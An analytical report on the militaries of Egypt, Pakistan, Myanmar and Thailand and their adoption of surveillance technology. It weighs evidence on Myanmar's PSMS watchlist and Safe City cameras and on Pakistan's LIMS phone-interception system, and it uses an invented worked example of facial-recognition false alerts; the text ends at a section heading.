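# Praetorian militaries in Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand and their adoption of AI

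## What is a praetorian military, and how do these four hold power?

A praetorian military is an armed force that rules a country or holds a lasting veto over who governs it. Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand all have one. Generals have seized the government in each of these countries, most recently in Myanmar in 2021, and civilian politicians there cannot expect to govern for long against the army's wishes. These armed forces, and the police and intelligence services that work with them, have acquired surveillance cameras, phone-monitoring equipment, drones and data-analysis software. Some of this equipment uses artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it does not. Whether it helps soldiers keep or take power depends partly on how they already hold power.

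### The meaning of praetorianism

The word "praetorian" comes from the Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected the Roman emperor and used their position in the capital to put their own candidates on the throne. In *The Praetorian State and the Praetorian Army*, an essay first published in 1969, Perlmutter (2017) traced the Guard's influence to its monopoly on local military power, the lack of fixed rules of succession and the prestige of the Roman Senate. The Senate mattered because it could lend legality to an emperor whom soldiers had picked. Modern praetorian armies seek legality from parliaments, courts and kings in much the same way.

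Political scientists have disagreed about whether "praetorian" describes an army or a whole society. Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, used it for a society. He argued that where parties, parliaments and other institutions are too weak to channel the demands of everyone taking part in politics, each group presses its claims directly with whatever means it has: the wealthy bribe, students riot, workers strike and soldiers stage coups. In Pakistan, one of his examples, the civil service and army were better developed at independence than the political parties, which made it easier for officers to take power. India, by contrast, began with both a capable civil service and a well-organised ruling party.

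On this view, an army's own features explain little about whether it intervenes. Huntington found no convincing correlation between American military aid and coups, though critics blamed the aid for encouraging them. Most countries that had coups after receiving aid had experienced them just as often before. If he was right, new equipment should not make much difference either. But his evidence concerned weapons and training, and tools for watching politicians and voters may work differently. Brooker, in *Non Democratic Regimes*, also judges that Huntington's account reflects Latin American experience and has not proved widely applicable elsewhere.

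Other scholars give more weight to what soldiers want. May and Selochan (2004), in *The Military and Democracy in Asia and the Pacific*, review explanations based on threats to an army's budget or autonomy, the personal ambitions of coup leaders, and rivalry within the ranks. They cite an estimate that factions inside the military elite accounted for about a third of the plots, failed coups and successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1982.

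Perlmutter reserved the word "praetorian" for states in which the army is the leading political actor. The Thai political scientist Pawakapan (2022) summarises his criteria in *The Making of Thailand's Praetorian State*. The army intervenes often and can impose its choice of leaders and policies. It makes the final decisions on internal security and tends to rewrite constitutions to widen its own duties. Earlier writers had associated such behaviour with unprofessional soldiers. *Whither the Praetorian State?* (2011), a history of the term on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that Perlmutter also included armies with a fairly professional outlook. This broader definition matters for countries whose officers can run complex technical systems and still overthrow governments.

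El-Shimy's *Model Praetorian States* defines a praetorian system as one in which civilians serve in government only as long as the army permits. Such a system is sturdier than a military dictatorship, which can fall with its dictator, because the army keeps its position when a leader goes. Pawakapan points out that praetorian officers will drop a leader who has become a burden, as Egypt's did with President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and a Thai army faction did with Field Marshal Thanom Kittikachorn in 1973.

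### Moderators, guardians and rulers

In 1977 the political scientist Eric Nordlinger sorted praetorian armies into three types by how much they want to change and how much governing they do themselves. Moderators leave civilians in office and veto what they dislike. Guardians take over the government, but with limited aims such as restoring order, and according to Pawakapan they usually stay no more than two years. Rulers want to reshape politics and the economy and intend to stay indefinitely. Brooker reports that Nordlinger estimated rulers at roughly 10 percent of all military interventions.

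The scale fits these four states imperfectly because Nordlinger's "rulers" do away with elections and parties, while all four hold elections of some kind. Samuel Finer's older typology, which Brooker also describes, allows for direct military rule behind institutions that are only "civilian trappings, emanating from and dependent on the military". Among armies that stay behind the scenes, it separates those that intervene occasionally from those that control a civilian government continuously.

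| Country | Successful coups since 1945 | Who governs in 2026 | Place on Nordlinger's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1952, 2013 | President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, a retired field marshal | Ruler, behind civilian institutions |
| Myanmar | 1962, 1988, 2021 | President Min Aung Hlaing, who led the 2021 coup | Ruler, behind civilian institutions |
| Pakistan | 1958, 1977, 1999 | Elected politicians who depend on the army | Moderator, with near-continuous control |
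| Thailand | 1947, 1951, 1957, 1958, 1971, 1976, 1977, 1991, 2006, 2014 | Elected politicians, subject to the army's veto | Moderator |

Coup totals depend on the counting rule, and published figures for Thailand usually come to 12 or 13 successful coups since 1932. The overthrow of the absolute monarchy in 1932, a coup in June 1933 and the ten seizures from 1947 to 2014 make 12. Adding April 1948, when the officers behind the previous year's coup forced a prime minister to resign without a fight, makes 13. A stricter rule could exclude 1951 and 1971, when the army threw out the constitution but the prime minister kept his post, so arguably no government fell. Lists that include failed attempts are much longer.

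Some changes of power in Myanmar and Pakistan are also hard to classify as coups. May and Selochan record a coup in 1958 in Burma, as Myanmar was then called, but the prime minister had formally invited General Ne Win to form a caretaker government, and many lists of coups begin with 1962. *Military Disengagement from Politics* (2014) counts four military regimes in Pakistan, which together ruled for over thirty years. One began in 1969, when General Ayub Khan gave up the presidency to another general, Yahya Khan. It is therefore useful to distinguish a coup, which is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the government, from a takeover, which is any gain of ruling power by the military, including through legal changes that politicians make under military pressure.

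### Egypt and Myanmar: generals as presidents

Egypt's army moved along most of Nordlinger's scale within about two years. It let Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, win a free presidential election in 2012. In July 2013, after mass protests, it removed him. El-Shimy argues that officers who can exert power behind the scenes will rule openly, despite the risk of being blamed, when a dominant civilian party threatens the praetorian system itself. He contrasts Egypt with Tunisia, whose army he does not regard as praetorian and whose transition turned out differently.

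Sisi, the defence minister who led the coup, left the army and won the presidency in 2014. He has won two further elections without a serious challenger. Constitutional changes in 2019 lengthened presidential terms and allowed him to stay in office until 2030. They also gave the armed forces a duty to protect the constitution and democracy, which comes close to authorising them to intervene in politics.

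The army is also a large business. Its agencies and companies manage road and housing projects, produce cement and food, and sell fuel. They do not publish full accounts, so estimates of their share of the economy vary widely and none is very reliable. Officers could lose income and careers if a civilian government took charge of these firms.

It is harder to say whether the army or Sisi rules Egypt. In Brooker's summary, Finer saw that a president who comes from the army but governs without a junta or a cabinet of officers may be a personal ruler whom the army merely supports. The difference affects surveillance because an army that rules as an institution will mainly want to watch civilians, while a personal ruler also has reason to watch the army.

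Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021, and the uprising that followed grew into a civil war. In *Myanmar coup leader Min Aung Hlaing elected president*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Connor (2026) puts the toll at nearly 93,000 dead and more than 3.6 million displaced. The generals first promised an election for August 2023, then postponed it repeatedly as they lost territory. Voting took place in December 2025 and January 2026, in 263 of the country's 330 townships according to RANE, a commercial risk-analysis firm. Opposition forces boycotted the election or could not take part.

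The army's Union Solidarity and Development Party won more than 80 percent of the contested seats. Serving officers hold another quarter of parliament under the 2008 constitution, which the army wrote. On 3 April 2026 the new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes, days after he handed command of the armed forces to a close ally, General Ye Win Oo. The United Nations and Western governments had criticised the election as a sham. Connor reports that analysts saw the outcome as a technical change of form, with no real transfer of power.

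That judgement seems right, but the civilian form of government may still matter. RANE expects it to make the regime's institutions more durable while changing little on the battlefield. The army holds the major cities but, by most assessments, less than half of the territory. Cameras, checkpoints and phone monitoring are most useful to the army in the areas it holds.

### Pakistan and Thailand: elected governments on the army's terms

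Pakistan's last openly military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, left office in 2008. Elections since then have changed governments without settling who is in charge. No prime minister has ever completed a five-year term. Imran Khan took office in 2018, with the army's help, according to his opponents. He then fell out with the generals, lost a confidence vote in 2022 and went to prison the next year. In the February 2024 election, candidates aligned with his party won more seats than any other group, but his rivals formed the government.

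Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) calls this arrangement "hybrid" rule by civilians and soldiers, which the amendment formalised in November 2025. It also cites reports that the ruling party agreed to the amendment only after the military guaranteed its shaky government's tenure. Nobody has published the bargain, but the reports fit the pattern of a cabinet that depends on the army more than the reverse.

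The size of Pakistan's army adds to its influence. According to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, the army has about 550,000 of the armed forces' roughly 650,000 active personnel, and the forces have a role in internal security as well as external defence. Finer's category of complete but indirect control describes Pakistan better than "moderator", the nearest label on Nordlinger's scale, which understates how continuous the army's influence is.

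Thailand's army has been at every position on the scale. Pawakapan classes it as a ruler from 1947 to 1973, in 1976 and 1977, and under the junta that took power in May 2014. She classes General Prem Tinsulanonda's government in the 1980s as a guardian, although it lasted far longer than two years.

The Thai army's veto rests on laws that have outlasted the governments that made them. The leaders of the 1947 coup replaced an indirectly elected upper house with an appointed one that could delay legislation, and senates continued to be appointed until the 1997 constitution. A 1948 law confined the defence minister to policy and left routine business to officials. It also set up a 15-member Defence Council with only two politicians, and Pawakapan finds that officials have kept their large majority on it ever since. The 1974 constitution was written during a brief democratic period, but its drafters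 still extended the army's duties beyond war to protecting the monarchy, suppressing rebellion and riots, maintaining state security and supporting national development. Later constitutions followed that model.

The Thai military uses the monarchy to justify its power. Before the 2006 coup, Prem told army cadets that a government looks after soldiers as a jockey looks after a horse, but that the soldiers belong to the nation and the king.

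Direct military-backed rule in Thailand ended with the 2023 election, but the military kept its veto. The reformist Move Forward party came first, but senators appointed by the junta blocked its leader from becoming prime minister. The Pheu Thai party governed instead, after a deal with what Supalak Ganjanakhundee, an adviser to parliament's military affairs committee, calls a nexus of monarchy and military. He notes in Fulcrum's *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism* that two successive civilian defence ministers made little progress on promised reforms such as ending conscription. The 2025 border conflict with Cambodia then increased the army's influence further.

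Thais voted again in February 2026, and the conservative Bhumjaithai party came first. By then the senate had lost its say in choosing the prime minister, which had been one of the junta's tools. But an election does not by itself change the Defence Council or the army's broad legal duties, and the generals can keep a veto for years without using it if the winners do nothing they oppose.

### Soldiers, police and spies

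A surveillance system strengthens an army only if army officers run it or can access its data, and the four states divide surveillance differently between the army and other agencies. In Myanmar, the army and the police are hardly separate, because the 2008 constitution lets the commander-in-chief choose the minister of home affairs, who controls the police.

Egypt has more separate services. The Interior Ministry runs the police and the National Security Agency, which handles domestic intelligence. The General Intelligence Service answers to the president, and Military Intelligence belongs to the armed forces. A camera network run by Egypt's police may therefore serve Sisi without the army's involvement.

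Pakistan's most powerful spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence, formally reports to the prime minister, but a serving general heads it and military officers fill its senior posts, so it makes sense to count it with the army. The Intelligence Bureau is civilian, and the provinces handle most policing. In Thailand, the police and the National Intelligence Agency come under the prime minister. The Internal Security Operations Command (ISOC), which handles domestic security, also nominally comes under the prime minister, but the army chief is its deputy director. ISOC is the hardest of these agencies to classify because it is legally civilian but most of its working staff are military.

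### What counts as AI

AI is software that uses patterns learned from data to do tasks such as matching faces, sorting text or steering a drone. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. To build a facial recognition system, developers instead give a program many photographs, labelled to show which ones are of the same person. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until it can usually tell people apart. The finished system turns each new face into a list of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar lists. It reports likely matches, some of which are wrong, and an operator has to decide how close a match must be before anyone acts on it.

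Much digital surveillance is not AI by this test. A phone tap copies a call, an identity database returns the record for a name or number, and a watchlist check may only compare two lists. Deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it crosses a network, can work from fixed rules such as a list of forbidden sites, although some products add learned models to recognise disguised traffic. Sellers have an interest in calling all of this AI, and activists and generals can also have reasons to make a system sound formidable. A brochure or contract does not prove that a function works or that anyone has switched it on.

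The older systems supply data that AI can analyse. Speech recognition can turn thousands of recorded calls into text, which a program then searches for names and topics. Facial recognition can compare faces on a street camera with photographs from an identity-card register. Software can use phone companies' location records to pick out people who repeatedly meet. A government that has gathered such records for years can add the analysis later by buying a product or running an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's permission.

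## How does Myanmar's military check identities against its watchlists?

At checkpoints, airports and hotels in Myanmar, police and soldiers enter details from a person's identity card into a phone, tablet or computer, which searches a national database and shows whether that person is wanted. Activists and journalists call the system PSMS, short for Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System. Some police officers call it the "fugitive arrest machine". Travellers who have been checked describe a fairly ordinary database search, while several human rights groups describe a system that uses AI to recognise faces. The evidence better supports the travellers' description, although some cities have cameras that can match faces.

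### One traveller at a checkpoint

On 2 May 2025, as a bus from Yangon neared Mawlamyine, the capital of Mon State, the driver's assistant told passengers to put away their phones and asked for their identity cards. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes one passenger, a 32-year-old woman who uses the nickname Mee Mee. She had quit her medical studies after the coup to join the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), whose members refuse to work or study under the military. At the checkpoint, a policeman typed details from the cards into a tablet.

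The tablet connects to a database with a record for nearly every citizen. Some records mark the person as wanted, and an officer who sees the mark can arrest them on the spot. Mee Mee's bus drove on without trouble. The driver's assistant later told her that checking everyone would have taken too long, so the policeman had picked young people from areas where the resistance is strong, such as Rakhine and Magway.

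Police detained a woman flying from Tachileik, on the Thai border, on 12 August 2026. According to DVB's *တာချီလိတ်လေဆိပ်၌ PSMS စနစ်ဖြင့် အမျိုးသမီး ၁ ဦးကို စစ်တပ်က ဖမ်းဆီး*, a report in Burmese, airport police ran a PSMS check on the passengers and found that the local police had listed her as a fugitive in 2024. Soldiers arrived within about an hour and drove her away. One would expect the police to hand detainees to the army where the commander-in-chief chooses the minister in charge of the police.

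An alert does not always end in arrest. In Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, Ko Kaung Naing Oo, an official who had joined the CDM, described a check at a Tachileik bridge. An immigration officer scanned his card, entered his number and showed him the words "Black List" on the screen. The officer refused to let him leave the country but did not detain him. Others learn they are on the list only when police arrest them. Frontier Myanmar reports that a university student in Shan State found out this way in May 2025, after her record had linked her to "financing terrorism" for three years.

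Police can take a hotel's guest list and search for each name or number, so guests may never see the check. Police and soldiers in Bagan did this in September 2025 and arrested several CDM members, including nurses and teachers on a pilgrimage, according to EU SEE's *Myanmar Intensifies Digital Repression Infrastructure*. Hotels cannot easily refuse. In Taunggyi, the capital of Shan State, hotel and bus operators who do not comply face legal action, according to Shan News' *Military Council Intensifies Security Measures in Taunggyi Ahead of 2026 Election*.

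By November 2026 the checks had reached private homes in Yangon. A resident told DVB that soldiers, police, immigration officers and local officials came inside, photographed everyone present and compared their identity cards and household list with data on a tablet.

### Where the records come from

The Ministry of Immigration and Population began building the database in 2022 by digitizing its paper files. That September, the Ministry of Transport and Communications announced that this work had covered the records of 52 million people, close to the whole population. An announcement in June 2023 added more than 13 million household lists. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026), by the political scientist Su Mon Thazin Aung, appears to be mistaken in calling the 52 million records biometric, meaning that they contain physical measurements such as fingerprints. *Myanmar Military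 Junta's Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years* (Htaike Htaike Aung, 2025) traces the project through official announcements and shows that these records held biographical details such as names, birth dates and addresses. Biometric collection began separately in the capital, Naypyidaw, in April 2023, and the military claimed to have reached 7 million people by that August.

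The 52 million figure therefore refers to an unreliable digital copy of an old paper archive. An immigration officer in Ayeyarwady Region told Frontier Myanmar that staff "often had to guess what was written" on the paper forms. Staff got reliable information only when people came in person to register their biometrics.

At that appointment, officials scan the fingerprints, face and irises of anyone over the age of ten and record their personal details again. The person then receives a ten-digit Unique Identification number (UID) on a slip with a QR code. The military required a UID for border passes from April 2024 and for all passports from May 2024. It said schools, hospitals and banks would require one too, but in mid-2025 people told Frontier Myanmar they had needed it only for passports and border crossings. In April 2026 the immigration minister announced that schoolchildren aged ten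 would receive UIDs that June and July, according to Eleven Media's *Authorities to issue NRCs, UIDs to eligible basic education students from June–July* (2026).

Phone registration gives the military another way to find people. Aung San Suu Kyi's government began requiring customers to register their SIM cards in 2016, and the military enforced the rule much more strictly. According to the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar, the military ordered every user in March 2022 to register again with an identity-card number, full name, address and photograph of their face. Operators cut off people who did not comply, including thousands of Rohingya, a largely stateless Muslim minority whose members often have no identity card.

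In its September announcement the transport and communications ministry also said it would check SIM registrations against the national database. The local firm Naung Yoe won the contract for the registration system, worth about 7 billion kyat ($2.3 million). Once the records are matched, an officer who finds a number in an arrested activist's phone can look up its owner and mark that person's record without listening to any calls. In March 2026 the authorities also began linking each handset to its owner's identity card and SIM, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Internet Project warns of enhanced surveillance via new IMEI registration system*. Changing the SIM card may therefore no longer be enough to hide.

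A national census in October 2024 could have corrected many of the old files. More than 42,000 census-takers carried tablets, and Htaike Htaike Aung believes the answers went into a central database where officials could filter them for CDM members and young people liable to conscription. But the census-takers counted only about 32 million people. The ministry estimated another 19 million in places where it could not hold the census, so its information is probably most out of date where the army has least control.

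The immigration ministry denies that the identity system is for surveillance and describes it as a secure way to manage personal information, according to Biometric Update's *India pledges support for Myanmar digital ID pilot*. This denial is hard to reconcile with the wanted marks that police see at checkpoints.

### How many people are on the list, and how many has it caught?

The usual estimate is that the watchlist contains about 50,000 people. This figure comes from the Spring Revolution Database, an activist archive of alleged war crimes. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) quotes the archive as saying that version 1.2 of PSMS holds data on roughly that many targeted people, but does not explain how the archive obtained the number. Fulcrum also writes that enforcement mainly targets some 50,000 opponents, though it may be relying on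 the same source.

Frontier Myanmar traces the figure of 1,657 arrests attributed to PSMS between 7 March and 21 May 2025 to an Eleven Media report about the police in Mandalay Region. The total also included alleged common criminals and deserters from the army and police. Some of this context has been lost as the figure has been repeated. Human Rights Myanmar presents it as the result of a nationwide system, and Fulcrum says that PSMS flagged at least 1,657 people for arrest. The national total must be higher if other regions made any arrests with the system, but the number of political opponents among the 1,657 could be much lower. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway with paper lists.

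Reports of individual cases need similar caution. Shan News reports that Thet Htar Thuzar, a 29-year-old woman, was arrested at a checkpoint in Kalaw on 2 July 2025, while the Spring Revolution Database dates the arrest to 20 December. There is little reason to doubt that soldiers or police detained her, but at least one of the dates is wrong.

### Does PSMS recognise faces?

Human Rights Myanmar told the United Nations that PSMS combines AI with digital identity cards and facial recognition, and that it can identify people from their faces alone. Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* says the system also has access to bank accounts and social media activity. If these claims are right, soldiers could use a camera to identify people in a crowd.

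People who have watched the checks describe a manual process. Frontier Myanmar investigated the AI claims, and its sources said officials were checking personal details against the database by hand. Burma News International's article itself quotes a young man from Mawlamyine whose identity number soldiers had looked up on their phones. DVB wrote in November 2026 that officials were still typing in personal details. They also took photographs during the Yangon home visits. Facial recognition software could use these photographs, but DVB does not report that anyone ran them through it.

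Human Rights Myanmar has worded its claims less certainly elsewhere. In a table of the linked databases, its *Myanmar's repressive use of AI to counter "terrorism"* (2025) lists the ability to connect a face on camera to phone records and past locations under "potential AI functionality". In *Impact of digital surveillance on civic space in Myanmar* (2025), the group explained that its knowledge came from leaks, partner organisations and whistleblowers. Its 2026 submission said only that PSMS, cameras and internet-monitoring tools reportedly use advanced technology, "including perhaps facial recognition". Htaike Htaike Aung also offers the face-matching description as an assessment and presumes that the city cameras connect to PSMS.

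Two other accounts suggest that more of the checking may be automated. A security specialist told Fulcrum that the 2025 arrests appeared to have relied on automatic matches of names, numbers and faces, but an industry insider said in the same article that the system was not fully integrated and that officials still drew up watchlists by hand. In *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase*, Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026) mention reports of iris scans at roadblocks but concede that the full impact of PSMS is difficult to measure. Such scans are technically plausible because the ministry holds millions of iris records.

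The clearest example of biometric matching comes from the Thai border. An immigration official said in Burma News International's *Junta Adopts UID Smart Card System for Thailand-Myanmar Cross-Border Passes Myawaddy Myanmar- Thai Border* that staff enter a traveller's ten-digit number, then compare fingerprints and an eye scan with the stored record before issuing a pass. This confirms that the traveller is the person named on the card, which is much easier than finding an unknown face among tens of thousands.

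This evidence suggests that PSMS checks at the roadside are mostly database searches, with biometrics used at some borders and perhaps elsewhere. A database search is not AI, but it lets a policeman in Mawlamyine see a warrant issued years earlier in another state, which he could hardly have found in a paper archive.

It is also unclear where the software came from. Khit Thit Media, a Burmese news outlet, reported Russian help, and DVB also calls the software Russian. Others name the Chinese company Huawei. The Spring Revolution Database describes a Russian application that uses facial and biometric data provided by Huawei. Different companies could well have supplied different parts, but none of these reports includes a contract, and Frontier Myanmar could not confirm any of these accounts.

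### The Safe City cameras

The evidence for automatic face matching is stronger for the "Safe City" cameras that Myanmar's cities began installing before the coup. The authorities switched on 335 of them in Naypyidaw on 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the army seized power. According to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* (2021), the system scanned faces and number plates and alerted the authorities to any on a wanted list. Mandalay was due to have a similar system by mid-2021 and Yangon some time later.

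The military took over these plans and extended them. Reuters' *Myanmar extends Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities*, from 2022, cites three people with direct knowledge of the projects. They said that Mandalay had at least 300 cameras before the coup and was due to receive hundreds more, and that the military had told the city to hurry. Yangon had a traffic command centre and several brands of camera. Fulcrum puts Yangon's total before 2021 at around 3,000 cameras. At least five more cities had started projects since the coup, including Mawlamyine, which already had over 200 cameras. Chinese companies made the cameras, but local contractors sometimes bought cheaper facial recognition software from elsewhere. Reuters could not see the contracts or visit the cities.

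Nyi Thuta, a former army captain, told Reuters that soldiers staffed the camera control rooms he had visited in Naypyidaw. Reuters could not verify his account. He left the army within weeks of the coup, so he could not describe what happened later.

The military could now take the stored photographs it needs for face matching from police files, SIM registrations and the face scans taken for UID numbers. Fulcrum says that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching faces from camera footage, but it describes no particular case. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026), from the conflict-data organisation ACLED, says that AI cameras combined with identity and biometric databases have greatly expanded the military's ability to find opponents. It does not separate arrests that began with a camera from those that began with an identity card.

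### Why matching faces and matching numbers fail differently

If the military did use facial recognition at every checkpoint, and 50,000 of the country's 52 million people were on the watchlist, one million checks would include about 962 people on the list. Software that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented) would produce about 865 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones.

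More than half of the people flagged would therefore be wrongly flagged, even though the software had correctly cleared 99.9 percent of those not on the list. There are about a thousand unlisted people for every listed one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many mistakes. The result would change if officers required a closer match before acting, or if they checked only people they already suspected.

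| Invented case, per million checks | Listed people checked | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers, 90% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 962 | 865 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Stricter match, 80% caught, 0.01% wrongly flagged | 962 | 769 | 100 | 89% |
| Suspected group with 1% listed, 90% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

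Even the first row assumes very good software. Each check compares one face with 50,000 stored faces, so limiting false alerts to one check in a thousand requires an error rate of about one wrong match in 50 million comparisons. Bad light and old photographs make that harder. Human Rights Myanmar also suspects that developers trained the military's systems mainly on photographs of men from the Bamar majority, which would lead to more false matches for women and ethnic minorities, but it cites no test. Selective checks would add to any such bias, and the policeman on Mee Mee's route was already choosing passengers by age and home region.

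A search by identity number looks for an exact match, so a person cannot trigger an alert just by resembling someone who is wanted. Most mistakes come from the records and the people who type them in. A clerk may have misread a handwritten digit, an informer may have made a false accusation, or an old warrant may still be on file. Someone listed by mistake will then trigger an alert at every checkpoint until an official corrects the record, and officers may trust the result too much because the number matches exactly.

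The search also misses anyone who carries another person's card or a good forgery. The border official said that staff had introduced biometric checks because people were using fake cards, and in November 2024 state newspapers announced 23 arrests over forged UIDs in passport applications. Facial recognition would catch some of these people, so the military has a practical reason to want it, even if its officers still type in numbers today.

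### Conscription, bribes and cancelled journeys

The military began enforcing conscription in 2024, and the same database helps it find recruits. It has a related tool, the National Service Information Management System, for identifying travellers who are eligible to serve. DVB reported from Yangon that home checks intensify whenever a new intake of conscripts is due. A person close to the military told DVB that the visits let officials round up recruits and catch opponents at the same time.

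How much of this depends on PSMS is less clear. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Escalates Arbitrary Arrests in Yangon Ahead of New Conscription Cycle* (2026) reports that an underground group, the Rangoon Scout Network, counted 166 arrests in Yangon between April and mid-July 2026, but it says the authorities used various tactics. ACLED finds that targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay regions. The army controls these areas tightly, so it could carry out night raids there without any database.

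The checks have also given officials new opportunities to take bribes. A driver in Mon State told Burma News International that soldiers at the Mawlamyine checkpoint inspected a teacher's phone and nearly arrested her, but let her go after she paid them. CNI News (2026) asked the immigration ministry about officials who demand money from travellers because their cards are out of date. The ministry replied that checkpoint staff had no authority to do so and that victims could call the complaint numbers posted there, though few CDM members would probably do so.

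Corruption also weakens the system, because brokers with government contacts sell people access to their own records. One CDM teacher in Yangon paid 70,000 kyat, about $16, and learned that his record did not mention the movement. He told Frontier Myanmar that he could then travel in peace. Someone whose record did mention it would know to stay off the main roads.

Many people cannot be sure what is in their records, and some respond by travelling less. The young man whose number the soldiers looked up in Mawlamyine now tries not to go out unless he has to, even though they found nothing against him. Su Mon Thazin Aung argues in Fulcrum that such self-restraint spreads long before a surveillance system is complete, because people see others arrested and cannot tell who will be next. The evidence is mainly interviews, so the extent of the self-restraint is uncertain, but the mechanism is believable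 and would work even if police typed every number into a tablet by hand.

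## How does Pakistan's military monitor phones and internet traffic?

Pakistan's armed forces and their main spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), can listen to calls and read text messages through the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), which phone companies must connect to their networks. The civilian telecoms regulator runs a second system, the Web Monitoring System (WMS 2.0), which inspects and blocks internet traffic. The police use phone-location records and street cameras, a few of which recognise faces. The evidence on LIMS is better than that on most of Myanmar's equipment because the phone companies described the system to a court. There is much less evidence that AI analyses what LIMS collects.

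### How LIMS came to light

Recordings of private phone calls began to spread on Pakistani social media in 2022. In one, a woman, apparently Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, asked an aide to sell watches that Khan had acquired from the state's store of official gifts. Other recordings seemed to implicate a Supreme Court judge, Mazahar Naqvi, in corruption. He resigned in January 2024, and a judicial council later found him guilty of misconduct. The recordings may well have exposed real wrongdoing, but they also showed other judges that phone tapping could damage their careers.

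Bushra Bibi and the son of a former chief justice, whose calls had also leaked, went to the Islamabad High Court. The lawyer Qazi (2025) follows the case through the court papers in *The Politics of Exposure*. Justice Babar Sattar asked who had made the recordings, and government departments replied that no agency had permission or the technical means to tap phones. The ISI said it could not trace who had posted the clips. The regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), admitted that phone companies had to maintain interception equipment but claimed that it was not in use.

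These denials were hard to believe. According to news reports that Sattar put to the government in May 2024, ISI and the civilian Intelligence Bureau had admitted to the Supreme Court in 2015 that they were tapping thousands of phones. By then he had brought the phone companies into the case, including the four that share 99 percent of the mobile market. On 25 June 2024 they told him how LIMS works.

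### From a phone number to a recording

The companies said they had to "finance, import, and install" LIMS at a surveillance centre for use by "designated agencies", according to a report on the court order in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The companies did not tell the court which agencies.

An agent at the centre enters a phone number, or the serial number of a SIM card or handset. The request goes straight into the company's network, and nobody at the company has to approve it. One server sends back the person's text messages, call records and other metadata (data about a communication, such as its time and the numbers involved). Another server copies the content that passes through the network, including calls, video and web pages. The monitoring centre stores this material, so agents can replay calls later. The companies told Sattar that they could not see which customers the agencies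 were watching, or how often.

Encryption limits what the agent learns. LIMS collects ordinary calls and text messages inside the phone company's network, where encryption doesn't hide their content. According to *Pakistan*, Amnesty International's statement on its 2025 investigation of both systems, LIMS also shows the full content of web pages sent over HTTP, the older, unencrypted protocol. With HTTPS, which most sites now use, the agent can see which site a person visited but not what they read or typed there.

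LIMS also copies encrypted WhatsApp traffic but cannot decrypt it. The companies say an agency could ask the app's owner to decrypt it. Ramsha Jahangir, a journalist who covers digital rights, told Dawn that technology firms were unlikely to agree without a court order. WhatsApp says it does not hold the keys to its users' messages, so even a court order might not help much.

| Activity | What LIMS can show | What encryption hides |
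|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call or text message | The content, the numbers, the time and the phone's location | Nothing |
| Website over HTTP | The site and the page's content | Nothing |
| Website over HTTPS | The site | The page's content and anything the user types |
| WhatsApp | Use of the app | The words of messages and calls |
| Virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel | Use of a VPN | The sites visited through it |

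Metadata alone can frighten people. A journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned anyone he spoke to, even on WhatsApp, about why he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family. Officials could have identified these contacts through LIMS, but they could also have used informers or broken into his phone. EUAA's *Authorities' surveillance capabilities, including online* notes that other journalists described actual or attempted hacking of their email and WhatsApp accounts.

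Encryption is also little help once the police have the phone and can unlock it. Qazi cites a 2023 report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that, since at least 2012, Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency and several police units had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite that copy data from seized phones. Pakistani officials confirmed that they had an old version of the tools.

### Four million phones at once

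The phone companies must make sure that agencies can monitor up to 2 percent of their customers through LIMS. Sattar estimated that this would let the agencies monitor more than four million people at once, and Amnesty uses the same figure. That figure is the system's capacity, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many phones they actually monitor.

The estimate is also a little high. Aaj English TV gives the regulator's figures behind it as about 192 million mobile subscriptions and 2.5 million fixed lines. Two percent of those is just under 3.9 million. The result exceeds four million only if the total includes some of the country's 136 million broadband subscriptions, most of which run on the same mobile phones. Many Pakistanis also have more than one SIM card, so four million subscriptions would belong to fewer than four million people.

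Jurre van Bergen, a technologist at Amnesty, thought the number could be higher. He told Reuters that all four big mobile companies had orders to connect to LIMS, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025). But Sattar's estimate already included their customers.

Even four million phones would produce far more calls than agents could listen to. If each monitored phone carried ten minutes of calls a day, listening to them all would take about 667,000 hours, or some 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Most recordings would therefore go unheard until someone became interested in a particular person. Speech recognition could turn them all into searchable text, and the agencies have an obvious reason to want it, but neither the companies' account to the court nor Amnesty's summary of its findings mentions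 it.

### Who is allowed to listen?

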